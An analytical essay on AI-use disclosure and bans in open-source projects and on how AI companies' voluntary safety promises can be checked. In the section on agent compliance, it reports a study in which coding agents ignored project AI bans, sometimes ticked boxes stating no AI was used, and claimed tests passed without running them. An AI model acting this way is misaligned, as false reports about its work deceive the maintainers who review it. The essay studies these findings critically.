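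Journals could lower this penalty by not showing reviewers the statement until they have judged the paper. Leysen and colleagues make a similar suggestion for AI reviewers. Editors would still have the information if they needed it later.

### Labels on code

Programmers on open-source projects can disclose AI use in the commit message, a short note attached to each recorded change to the code. The message can end with a label such as "Assisted-by", followed by the name of the AI tool. The label stays in the project's history, so if a tool later turns out to cause bugs or copyright problems, maintainers can find every change it helped to make.

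Linux developers debated labels for AI-assisted patches in 2025 after one of them, Sasha Levin, revealed in a talk that a language model had generated one of his patches, which surprised even the maintainer who had accepted it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes proposals for the labels "Generated-by", "Co-developed-by" and "Assisted-by". One developer objected that a permanent label was free advertising for the tools. Another, Mark Brown, expected people to use AI regardless of the rules and saw this as a reason to encourage openness. The developers also disagreed about how much AI use should require disclosure, for example whether it should cover a tool that only completes a line of code.

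Some projects try to change the incentive directly. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of projects' AI policies, quotes a policy under which contributors face no penalty for using AI, but maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. In the formula, this lowers a and raises F. The threat still depends on p, and a maintainer acting on suspicion will sometimes reject honest work. Another project, picoclaw, requires every contributor to choose one of three descriptions of their AI use, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). The mildest covers work in which AI "provided suggestions or none at all", so people who used AI a little do not stand out from people who used none.

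Few contributors disclose AI use. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched the records of 11 quantum computing projects and eight established scientific tools for the programming language Python between January and September 2026. The table gives the figure for the median project in each group.

| | Quantum projects | Other scientific projects |
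|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that disclosed AI use | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Commits with an AI label | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Projects whose pull request form asks about AI | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

Disclosure of AI use in pull requests was about ten times as common in the group where every project's form asks for it as in the other group. Li and colleagues removed the form's own wording before counting, so the question was not counted as a disclosure. But the two groups differ in much more than their forms, and disclosure rates varied more within each group than between them.

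Commit messages provide a rough check because the forms ask about AI in pull requests but not in commits. Commit labels were about three times as common in the second group as in the first, while pull request disclosures were about ten times as common. If the second group simply used more AI or had more candid contributors, both rates should be higher by a similar factor. The gap is consistent with the idea that asking increases disclosure, but a comparison of medians from 19 projects cannot establish it.

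Actual AI use was almost certainly much higher than either disclosure rate. In a 2026 survey of people who use or develop quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered the question said they used AI for quantum tasks. A high disclosure rate can also mislead. In one project, half of the year's commits disclosed AI use, but one maintainer wrote 1,107 of the project's 1,145 commits that did so.

### Letting the tool disclose

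A maintainer who labels many commits as AI-assisted probably doesn't decide to disclose each time, because some coding tools add the label automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line naming Claude as a co-author unless the user turns this off. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) studied 14,300 commits from 7,393 projects, and almost all of the commits mentioned AI in some way. Of those that did, 31% clearly credited AI with generating or assisting the work, and the strongest predictor of a clear credit was which tool the programmer had used. Tools also differ in how much they do, and an agent that writes a whole change leaves more to disclose than a tool that finishes a line, but the result still suggests that disclosure depends heavily on the software.

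A default label works on people who are not affected by appeals to honesty. People who forget to disclose, do not know the rule or cannot decide whether a small amount of help counts will disclose without doing anything. Anyone who wants to hide AI use has to remove the label, which is harder to excuse than forgetting to add one. As labels become common, each attracts less attention, so the penalty for admitting AI use should fall.

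Default AI labels on commits are most like the pre-filled Danish tax return. But the tax agency can check the return against the employer's report, while a software project has no second record to check the label against. A programmer can turn the setting off, delete the line, or paste code from a chat window that never adds a label, and the maintainer will see an ordinary commit. Default labels therefore reduce careless and half-hearted concealment much more than determined concealment. To stop determined concealment, the toolmaker would have to keep its own record of AI use and let projects check it.

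Toolmakers can also turn the label off. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code for Claude Code. It included "Undercover Mode", a setting for Anthropic staff that removed signs of AI from their contributions to public projects. According to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a summary by the coding-tool maker Kilo, critics saw this as AI posing as human developers, while others thought the setting was mainly meant to keep internal code names from leaking.

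Default labels also depend on projects accepting AI-assisted work. Where a project bans it, the label is evidence of a violation, so anyone who intends to break the ban has a strong reason to remove the label.

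## What bans on AI-written code achieve in open-source projects

On February 27, 2024, Michał Górny proposed that Gentoo forbid AI-assisted contributions. The same day, another developer, Sam James, worried that the ban was slightly performative because Gentoo couldn't really enforce it and would depend on people's honesty, but thought it worth trying. Eleven days later, in the mailing-list thread *RFC*, Górny (2024) agreed that nobody could reliably detect such contributions and added that Gentoo would not want to hunt for them even if it could. The ban was meant "to make a statement that we don't want these" and to ask people kindly not to send them.

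The ban's author therefore expected that if it worked at all, it would work without anyone detecting AI-written code. Whether it can depends partly on what the ban is meant to achieve.

### What projects want from a ban

Arsenović (2024), in *RFC*, quoted Górny's proposal in full and then endorsed it. Górny gave three reasons for a ban. AI tools might reproduce copyrighted code that Gentoo has no right to use. They also produce plausible nonsense, and not every contributor is careful enough to catch it. Finally, he objected on ethical grounds to the AI companies' attitude to copyright, their energy use, and the layoffs and spam he blamed on them.

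*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the AI rules of 67 projects. Two of them, NetBSD (a free operating system) and QEMU (a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another), give copyright as the reason for restricting AI-written code. NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is "tainted", and its developers need the core team's written approval before adding any. QEMU declines whatever it believes contains AI-generated content, because the law on who owns such content is unsettled.

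The programming language Zig has a different aim for its ban, which is to save maintainers' time for newcomers who may become regular contributors. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026), the Zig Software Foundation's head of community, explains that maintainers could often write a change faster than they can coach a newcomer through a first pull request. They coach newcomers anyway because a few become trusted regulars whose later work is worth many times the effort. Cro compares this to poker, where one plays the person and not the cards. In Zig's experience, coaching people who submit a chatbot's code has mostly not been worth the effort, and the project already has more pull requests than it can review.

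An undetected breach does much more damage to NetBSD's aim of keeping out copied code than to Zig's aim. Someone who hides AI use through months of technical discussion has probably come to understand the code, which is most of what Zig wanted. But if that person gets copied code into NetBSD, the ban has failed completely, even if they understand the code well.

### How common bans are

Most open-source projects with a written AI policy allow AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* classified 281 policies, 245 from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and 36 from well-known projects and organizations. Of the 281, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9%, or 42 policies, forbid it. The researchers found no AI policy for seven in eight of the popular projects. Even if all 42 bans came from popular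 projects, only about 2% of those projects would have a known ban on AI-written code.

Policies are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. Of these policies, 27.8% forbid contributors to use AI in comments and discussions, and many of those allow AI-written code.

An earlier and smaller survey, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that 22% of 118 policies discouraged AI use. The later sample covered more projects and more kinds of document, so its lower figure doesn't prove that projects have relaxed their rules. At least one project, though, has replaced its ban with guidance for coding agents.

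Yang and colleagues sorted their 67 projects into three approaches.

| Approach | Projects | What the maintainers ask | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 14 | Should AI work come in at all? | NetBSD, QEMU |
| Conditions on AI use | 40 | Has a person disclosed it, checked it and taken responsibility? | llama.cpp, which allows AI only as an assistant and requires disclosure |
| One standard for all code | 13 | Is the change worth reviewing and maintaining? | curl, which sets the same licensing and quality duties with or without AI |

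Bans make up 21% of this group, but the researchers found many of the projects by following links from one AI policy to another, so the share is weak evidence of how common bans are in open source generally. The approaches also overlap, since 43% of the 40 projects that set conditions exclude something outright, such as entirely AI-generated pull requests.

### Whether a ban deters anyone

In January 2026 Linux developers were drafting guidelines for code made with automated tools. The draft did not ban such code, but one developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, wanted it to say more about "slop", a common name for low-quality AI output submitted in bulk. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called this pointless in the mailing-list thread about the draft (Torvalds 2026, *Documentation*). He argued that people who send slop will never label it as such, and that "the documentation is for good actors".

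This is a milder version of the economists' argument, in which some people do follow a written rule. It also divides people into good and bad actors, whereas the traffic-light experiments found a large group in between, perhaps 30%, who obey only if enough others do. A ban can change how this group behaves if it leads them to believe that other contributors follow it.

No published study appears to have measured how many contributors obey a ban on AI-written code, and Hora and colleagues list the question as future work. They cite a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) of 385 policies, in which adopting a policy was associated with more disclosure and fuller discussion during review. Most of those policies permit AI, so the result is weak evidence about bans. The closest evidence comes from Princeton, where students reported using AI much less when teachers banned it. That finding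 may not apply to open source, because maintainers often know a contributor only by username, whereas teachers know their students and grade them.

Researchers could study a ban's effect on AI use without identifying individual contributors. They could estimate a project's total AI use before and after the ban, then compare the change with that in similar projects without a ban.

The best-known case of developers obeying a ban is weaker evidence than it looks. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, was for years the most prominent project written in the Zig programming language. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Bun's developers keep their own version of the Zig compiler, which turns Zig code into a form computers can run. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported that in April 2026 they announced a change that made Bun compile four times faster, and said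 they did not plan to offer it to Zig because Zig bans AI-written code.

In the forum thread *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a core Zig developer replied that AI was irrelevant. The Zig team had long planned to speed up the compiler by the same method, but doing so safely required changes to the language. Bun's version lacked those changes, so it would sometimes fail at random when compiling correct programs. The team had also found another way to get a similar speedup, and Zig could now build its own compiler in 31 seconds instead of two minutes.

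So Zig probably lost nothing from the ban in this case, and Bun gave up little by respecting it. Bun also could hardly have broken the ban in secret. Its owner sells AI models and its developers talk openly about using them, so anyone at Zig would have guessed that the code was AI-written. Because the rule was close to verifiable for Bun, this case is weak evidence of whether an unknown contributor using a chatbot would follow it.

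A contributor who is willing to follow a ban may still break it unknowingly, because a coding agent now does much of the work. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real bugs to fix in copies of 49 projects with AI rules. Each agent made about 30 attempts in projects that ban AI contributions, and none declined because of the ban. The agents seldom looked for rules of any kind, and they opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs.

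Showing the agents the ban barely helped. The researchers copied its text into a file that the agents load automatically, but three of the four still never refused, and the fourth, GPT-5.5, refused in 3 of 30 runs. In a separate test, after each agent had finished, the researchers told it that the project bans AI contributions and asked it to withdraw the work. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied most often, in 7 of 30 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Agents sometimes ticked a box stating that no AI had been used.

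Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently. A person could also stop the agent from submitting its work, but only if they knew about the ban. It therefore matters a good deal whether contributors read a project's rules themselves, and nobody seems to have counted how many do.

### Who pays for obeying

Even a ban that most people obey can leave a project with a lot of AI-written code. Suppose a project has 100 contributors, 60 of whom use AI. Each AI user submits three pull requests a month, and everyone else submits one. The project then bans AI, and 40 of the 60 users stop using it, which would be high compliance for a rule that nobody can check. The maintainers have time to review 70 pull requests a month and choose them at random.

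| | Before the ban | After 40 users stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pull requests | 180 | 60 |
| Other pull requests | 40 | 80 |
| AI's share of the total | 82% | 43% |
| Reviews a month for someone who never used AI | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Reviews a month for a user who stopped | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Reviews a month for a user who carried on | 0.95 | 1.50 |

Two-thirds of the AI users obeyed the ban, but AI's share of submissions fell by only about half because each person who kept using AI submitted three times as much as anyone else. For that share to fall below 5%, 59 of the 60 AI users would have to stop.

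The ban reduces the maintainers' load from 220 pull requests a month to 140. It also helps people who never used AI, since their work is now more likely to get a review. But the 40 people who obeyed submit a third as many pull requests as before and get about half as many reviews, while the 20 who ignored the ban get over 50% more reviews. Those who obey can see that they would get three times as many reviews if they broke the ban.

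Detection would narrow this gap. If maintainers only discarded the AI-written pull requests they recognized, they would need to recognize two in three to close it. At the 48% catch rate of Xu and colleagues' code detector, a rule-breaker would still get about 1.6 times as many reviews as an honest contributor. Expelling people who are caught would make breaking the ban riskier for anyone who wants to stay in the project.

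The example assumes that people who obey a ban are otherwise like those who don't. But people who respect a project's wishes are probably also the ones who test an AI tool's code before they submit it. So a ban may remove much of the careful AI work and leave the careless work, which is the kind Torvalds had in mind.

### Grounds for saying no

Stoakes (2026) agreed that no document would get rid of slop, but in the same thread gave Torvalds two other reasons to write something firmer. One was to stop the technology press from reporting that Linux now accepts AI patches like any others, because such reports could bring in a flood of them. The other was to have a text to point to when rejecting a series of patches.

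A maintainer does not strictly need a rule to refuse a pull request. An open-source license lets people copy and change the code, but, as *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) points out, it gives nobody a right to have their changes reviewed. Many maintainers already reject pull requests without much discussion. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as slop. They found 1,786, in just 76 projects. Maintainers typically closed them within three days and in most cases gave no reason. Stated reasons ranged from code that would not build to "looks AI to me".

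A published ban makes such a refusal less personal. Arguing that the code is good no longer helps the contributor, because the ban applies regardless of quality. It is hard to tell how much time this saves, because a maintainer who used to argue about quality may now have to argue about whether the contributor used AI.

In a forum thread titled *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, someone writing for the Zig team explained that the team closes a pull request and bans the contributor if it suspects AI use. Another user replied that this leads reviewers to dwell on punctuation, unusually thorough tests and comments that are "a little too articulate". Honest contributors who write careful comments have some reason to worry about this policy.

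Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks reviewers can usually recognize AI-assisted pull requests. In a statement that Willison quotes, he admits that Zig has surely missed some, but says that AI makes different mistakes from people and that these are easy to spot. He also says that people used to coding with agents have "a certain digital smell", as obvious to everybody else as a smoker's smell is to non-smokers.

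Kelley may well be right about the people Zig caught, but reviewers never learn about the ones they missed, so their confidence doesn't show what share they catch. If they recognize AI by its mistakes, they will tend to catch careless users and miss skilled ones. This has already happened in Linux, where Steven Rostedt, an experienced kernel developer, unknowingly accepted an AI-generated patch from Sasha Levin. In a message that Stoakes quotes, Rostedt says the incident started the whole debate. As models make fewer mistakes, more AI-generated patches will pass undetected.

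Conversation seems to be a better test for AI use than the code itself. Cro reports that some contributors explicitly denied using AI, then gave themselves away in the follow-up discussion by passing off a chatbot's wrong answers as their own. Discussion also shows whether a contributor understands the change, which suits Zig's aim of finding people who do. These cases also show that the ban did not stop some contributors from using AI and lying about it.

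Many of the people who send slop have no standing in a project to lose, so the threat of expulsion is weak, especially for anyone who never meant to come back. In data from Raskin and colleagues, 1,074 accounts had opened the flagged pull requests, and the typical account had opened only one.

### Who takes the blame

A ban may also affect who is at fault if copied code gets into a project. Like many projects, Gentoo requires contributors to sign a certificate of origin. They certify either that they created the code at least in part and have the right to submit it, or that it builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable license. In the 2024 thread, Rich Freeman argued that the certificate made a ban redundant. Ulrich Müller saw the ban as a much-needed clarification of how the certificate applies to AI-generated code. Kenton Groombridge added that people who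 use an AI tool can hardly check what they are certifying, because they cannot see which code the tool was trained on.

Given Groombridge's point, a contributor to a project without a ban can sign in good faith and later say that nothing suggested the chatbot's code was a problem. A ban removes that excuse and lets the project show that it told contributors not to submit such code. It is unclear whether that would help in court, and the project would still have to deal with the code.

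Projects can also allow AI and hold the contributor responsible for the code. The media player mpv, for example, requires whoever submits code to take full responsibility for it and to confirm that its license permits the submission. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of policies hold the human contributor accountable. A rule like mpv's would work as well as a ban if a project only wanted to establish who is to blame.

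The ban could also reduce the amount of risky code. Suppose that one in 500 AI-assisted pull requests contains something the project cannot legally use, and that the project in the invented example accepts them all. With 180 a month, the chance of at least one such problem in a given month is about 30% (1 − 0.998¹⁸⁰). With 60 a month, it is about 11%. Over a year, the chances rise to 99% and 76%. If the project pays for each problem it finds, the drop from 180 to 60 cuts its expected bill by two-thirds, but it still can't promise its users that the code is clean.

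### Choosing one's contributors

Górny hoped that Gentoo could advertise itself as "made by real people". Such a statement can attract people who dislike AI and deter those who rely on it, though it can't stop someone determined to lie about using it. Freeman doubted that the slogan would win Gentoo many users. He also warned that a community that loses a tenth of its members over each ethical stand will eventually have almost no one left.

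Which of them is right probably depends on whether a project has too many contributors or too few. Zig has too many, so turning away an AI user frees time for someone else. Other projects are also under growing pressure. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that 294 projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week after contributors took up AI tools than they otherwise would have. That is fewer than two per project on average, but some large projects received far more. Maintainers also merged pull requests from one-time contributors 18% less often than expected.

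A small project with one overworked maintainer and few volunteers has more to lose from a ban. According to studies that Hora and colleagues cite, developers were using coding agents in close to 30% of GitHub projects in early 2026, and in 76% of new ones. A ban therefore limits a project to a shrinking group of contributors and excludes some people who do good work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers later undid changes credited to Claude Code 32% less often than changes by people. Many of those changes presumably came from a project's regular developers, so the figure is a poor guide to the quality of changes from strangers.

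In 2026, Bun's developers used AI agents to rewrite it from Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days, as Willison describes. They said they switched because of a long list of memory errors that Rust would have prevented, and they praised Zig for getting Bun that far, so Zig's ban may have played no part in the decision. Nobody seems to have compared how many contributors join and leave projects with and without bans, so the main evidence that bans attract good people is Zig's own account.

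### Replacing the ban with conditions that maintainers can check

Much of maintainers' objection to AI-written code is the time it takes to review, which they can limit without knowing how the code was written. A participant in the Zig thread suggested exempting proven contributors from the ban. Other projects have gone further and ask for things they can see. The table gives examples, mostly from the surveys by Yang and colleagues and by Hora and colleagues. The Ghostty rule comes from *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), and the Linux wording comes from a draft that Rostedt discussed with Stoakes in *Documentation* (2026).

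| The worry | The condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The contributor doesn't understand the code | Explain and defend it during review | Draft guidelines for Linux |
| The code doesn't work | Include the results of tests | Kornia, a computer vision library |
| Nobody wanted the change | Get the idea accepted before sending code | Ghostty, a terminal program |
| There are too many pull requests | Have no more than three open at once | Kilo Code, a coding tool |
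| The contributor is a stranger | Find a trusted member to vouch for them | Projects that use Vouch, a system for such lists |

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Software can count open pull requests and look up a name on a list. A maintainer can rerun tests, which is useful because the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment sometimes wrote that all tests had passed when they had not run them. The duty to explain one's code is the most common kind of condition, since 67.3% of policies demand close human involvement, but it is also the easiest to fake. In a written discussion, a chatbot can supply the explanation as well as the code. This may be partly why so many policies forbid AI in comments, but maintainers cannot verify the origin of a comment any more than the origin of code. A live conversation or a working relationship that lasts for months is harder to fake.

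Coding agents also follow checkable rules more readily than bans. In the same experiment, the weakest agent ran a project's required tests in only 4% of runs, but after one message pointing out the omission, it ran them every time. After the same message, the other agents ran them in at least 90% of the runs in which they had first failed to. A project could therefore have a simple program check each pull request and send it back once with a note of what is missing. Yang and colleagues conclude that a project that wants its ban followed must enforce it outside the agent, for example with a program that closes AI-written pull requests. Such a program would first have to recognize which pull requests are AI-written.

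Lists of trusted contributors shift the problem to newcomers, who need to know someone in the project before they can show their ability. A member of the Zig team wrote that it would be a bad sign if Zig stopped being open to newcomers. Projects can also trust the wrong person. Users in the thread brought up XZ, a widely used compression tool in which a contributor spent years earning the maintainer's confidence and then planted a backdoor.

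A few projects have stopped accepting any outside code. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes pull requests from strangers, a policy its maintainers describe as temporary until GitHub offers better ways to manage them. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts pull requests only from its own maintainers. Such rules are fully verifiable because a project knows who its maintainers are. Some of the maintainers who refuse all outside code use AI heavily themselves, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, so they no longer need other people to write code for them.

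The curl project, which maintains a program for transferring data over the internet, changed the incentive instead. It used to pay people who reported security flaws, but AI made it easy to invent plausible ones in the hope of a reward, so the project stopped paying. In the deterrence model, this reduces the gain from a breach, which works even when the probability of detection is zero, although honest researchers lost their reward too.

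Revisions to projects' AI policies show a similar shift. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted to AI policy, nearly all created in 2026, and found that about half had already changed. Of the 31 changes whose authors clearly explained them, eight tightened quality controls and only three restricted AI use further. One author summarized the change as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission".

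However, projects cannot use any of these conditions to tell where code came from. NetBSD and QEMU would therefore give up the aim of their bans if they replaced them with tests and limits, and Gentoo would have to drop two of its three reasons for its ban.

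## How AI companies keep promises that outsiders cannot check

When a frontier AI developer makes a promise about its internal conduct, outsiders may have nothing to examine except the promise, whereas a software maintainer who can't tell where code came from can at least read the code. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models before release, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

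Outsiders can check some promises much better than others. The table also includes a promise OpenAI made separately that month to reserve computing power for safety research.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with each new model | Whether the report appeared, and when | Whether it leaves out bad results |
| Let outside experts test a model before release | What the testers are free to tell them | What the company kept from the testers |
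| Protect the weights from theft | Security policies that the company chooses to publish | Whether employees follow them |
| Reserve computing power for safety research | The announcement | Who uses the machines |

Testing before release is partly visible because the testers can describe the conditions they worked under. In April 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raised concerns about how little time it had to test OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The public learned that the testing was short, but not what longer testing would have found.

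### What the companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before the whole team settled the rest, so small differences between companies mean little.

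| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what the models should not do | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every risk that the commitments name | 2 |
| Have a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

The companies' average score for protecting model weights was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google met one, and the other eleven companies met none.

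A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, and that too much openness about security can weaken it. The scores can't show that companies neglect hidden promises more than visible ones, because hidden promises would score lower even if companies kept all their promises equally well.

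The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws is a fairer test, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports. Eight companies still scored zero, and the average was 34%. The programs that existed also had large gaps. One year after the first promises, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered no rewards for reports of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the commitment was so vague that a program with such gaps arguably complied with it.

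Some of the high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A high score also doesn't show that a commitment changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same thing already. OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-release testing since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. Forum members may take the commitments more seriously, but they are also large companies that already published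 a good deal about their models.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not specified which model capabilities would make them pause development. A company with such a framework has kept its promise to publish one while committing to very little that outsiders could later show it had failed to do.

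Those grades measure the quality of the written plans. Outsiders can't see whether companies follow those plans, and no published scoring appears to measure it.

### How promises have failed

In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ten months later, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the company disbanded the team after both of the team's heads resigned, as Quartz also reported. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for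 AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised, which it never made clear. One of Fortune's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The size of the shortfall also depends on which total the percentages are measured against. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled in the year after the pledge, 5% of the July 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the new total, and a team that got 1% to 2% would have been short by much less than the headline figure suggests. If most of the power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, although disbanding the team made it hard to see how OpenAI would keep it. Even an auditor with complete records of what the team received could not have determined whether OpenAI had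 broken its promise.

The shortfall became public within a year, much sooner than Grimes's leak rates would suggest for such a secret. The people who knew about it were the ones it harmed, and their team had just collapsed. A promise to reserve something for a particular group of employees may be easier to enforce than other promises outsiders cannot check, because those employees can tell when it is broken and have a reason to speak up.

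OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was also a partly hidden failure. OpenAI rushed its internal safety tests in one week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had promised to test its models and did test this one, so the complaint was about how well it tested.

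Other failures were visible to everyone. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. Such testing is voluntary, so Anthropic may not have broken a promise, but the institute knew it had not received the model.

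Companies can also abandon a promise openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It said that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It retained promises it could carry out alone, such as publishing regular risk reports.

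That argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little to slow its rivals. But Anthropic knew it had rivals in 2023. The difference was that keeping the commitment had come closer to requiring a sacrifice, which is when such a commitment is supposed to bind. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cite the February decision.

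The table sorts these cases by whether more access for outsiders would have helped.

| Case | How outsiders found out | Was verification the problem? | What else was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Leaks to the press | Yes | A definition of the 20% |
| One week of tests for GPT-4o | A whistleblower | Partly | A minimum standard for testing |
| Late or missing safety reports | They looked for the report | No | A penalty |
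| Rewards that exclude flaws in models | They read the program's rules | No | A precise promise |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Anthropic published the change | No | Anything that stopped Anthropic from changing it |

Companies broke, weakened or withdrew the promises in this list even though outsiders could easily check most of them, so better verification would not have been enough. But the list is biased because it leaves out secret breaches that nobody revealed. For example, nobody knows how many companies have neglected the security of their model weights without a theft or an employee exposing it.

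### What makes a hidden promise costly to break

A company can't hide a breach from the employees who carry it out, and the risk of exposure grows with their number and their willingness to talk. Companies can discourage employees from talking. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the promise.

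California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only some kinds of disclosure. A safety researcher who reported that a model's safeguards had failed would probably qualify. An engineer who reported that the safety team was short of computing power might not, and neither would be protected for telling a newspaper instead of the authorities.

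SB 53 also turns some promises into legal duties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for misleading answers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

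Whether a penalty deters a company depends heavily on its size. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $60 million by using computing power that its framework reserves for safety tests. If the only cost were one $1 million penalty, the breach would be profitable even if California were certain to find out. The largest European fine would be $600 million, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of detection were above 10%. That fine applies only if the company also breaks a duty under the AI Act or misleads the Commission. The Californian penalty is more useful because it can lead to a lawsuit, which can bring internal records into court and alarm customers and investors.

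Laws against false statements apply only when a company makes a statement. A company that made a promise in good faith in 2023, later dropped it and never mentioned it again may not have lied. If the company must report regularly on the promise, it has to either admit the breach or deny it. To deny it falsely, the company also needs employees to draft and approve the denial, and some of them may refuse.

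These rules do little to stop companies from openly revising their promises. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A company can therefore lawfully withdraw an inconvenient promise, as long as it does so publicly. It can also write a vaguer framework from the start, since it can be punished only for breaking what it wrote.

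Consumer-protection law covers promises that no AI law mentions, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads its customers about something that matters to them. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about the privacy of their data, and agreed to an order barring further deception. Users could not see what Facebook did with their data, just as the public cannot see how an AI company guards its weights. After a whistleblower and journalists exposed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data, the FTC charged Facebook with violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

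CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena does not mean that either company did anything wrong, but it can force a company to hand over records that researchers and journalists would never see. The FTC may therefore be able to check promises that the public cannot.

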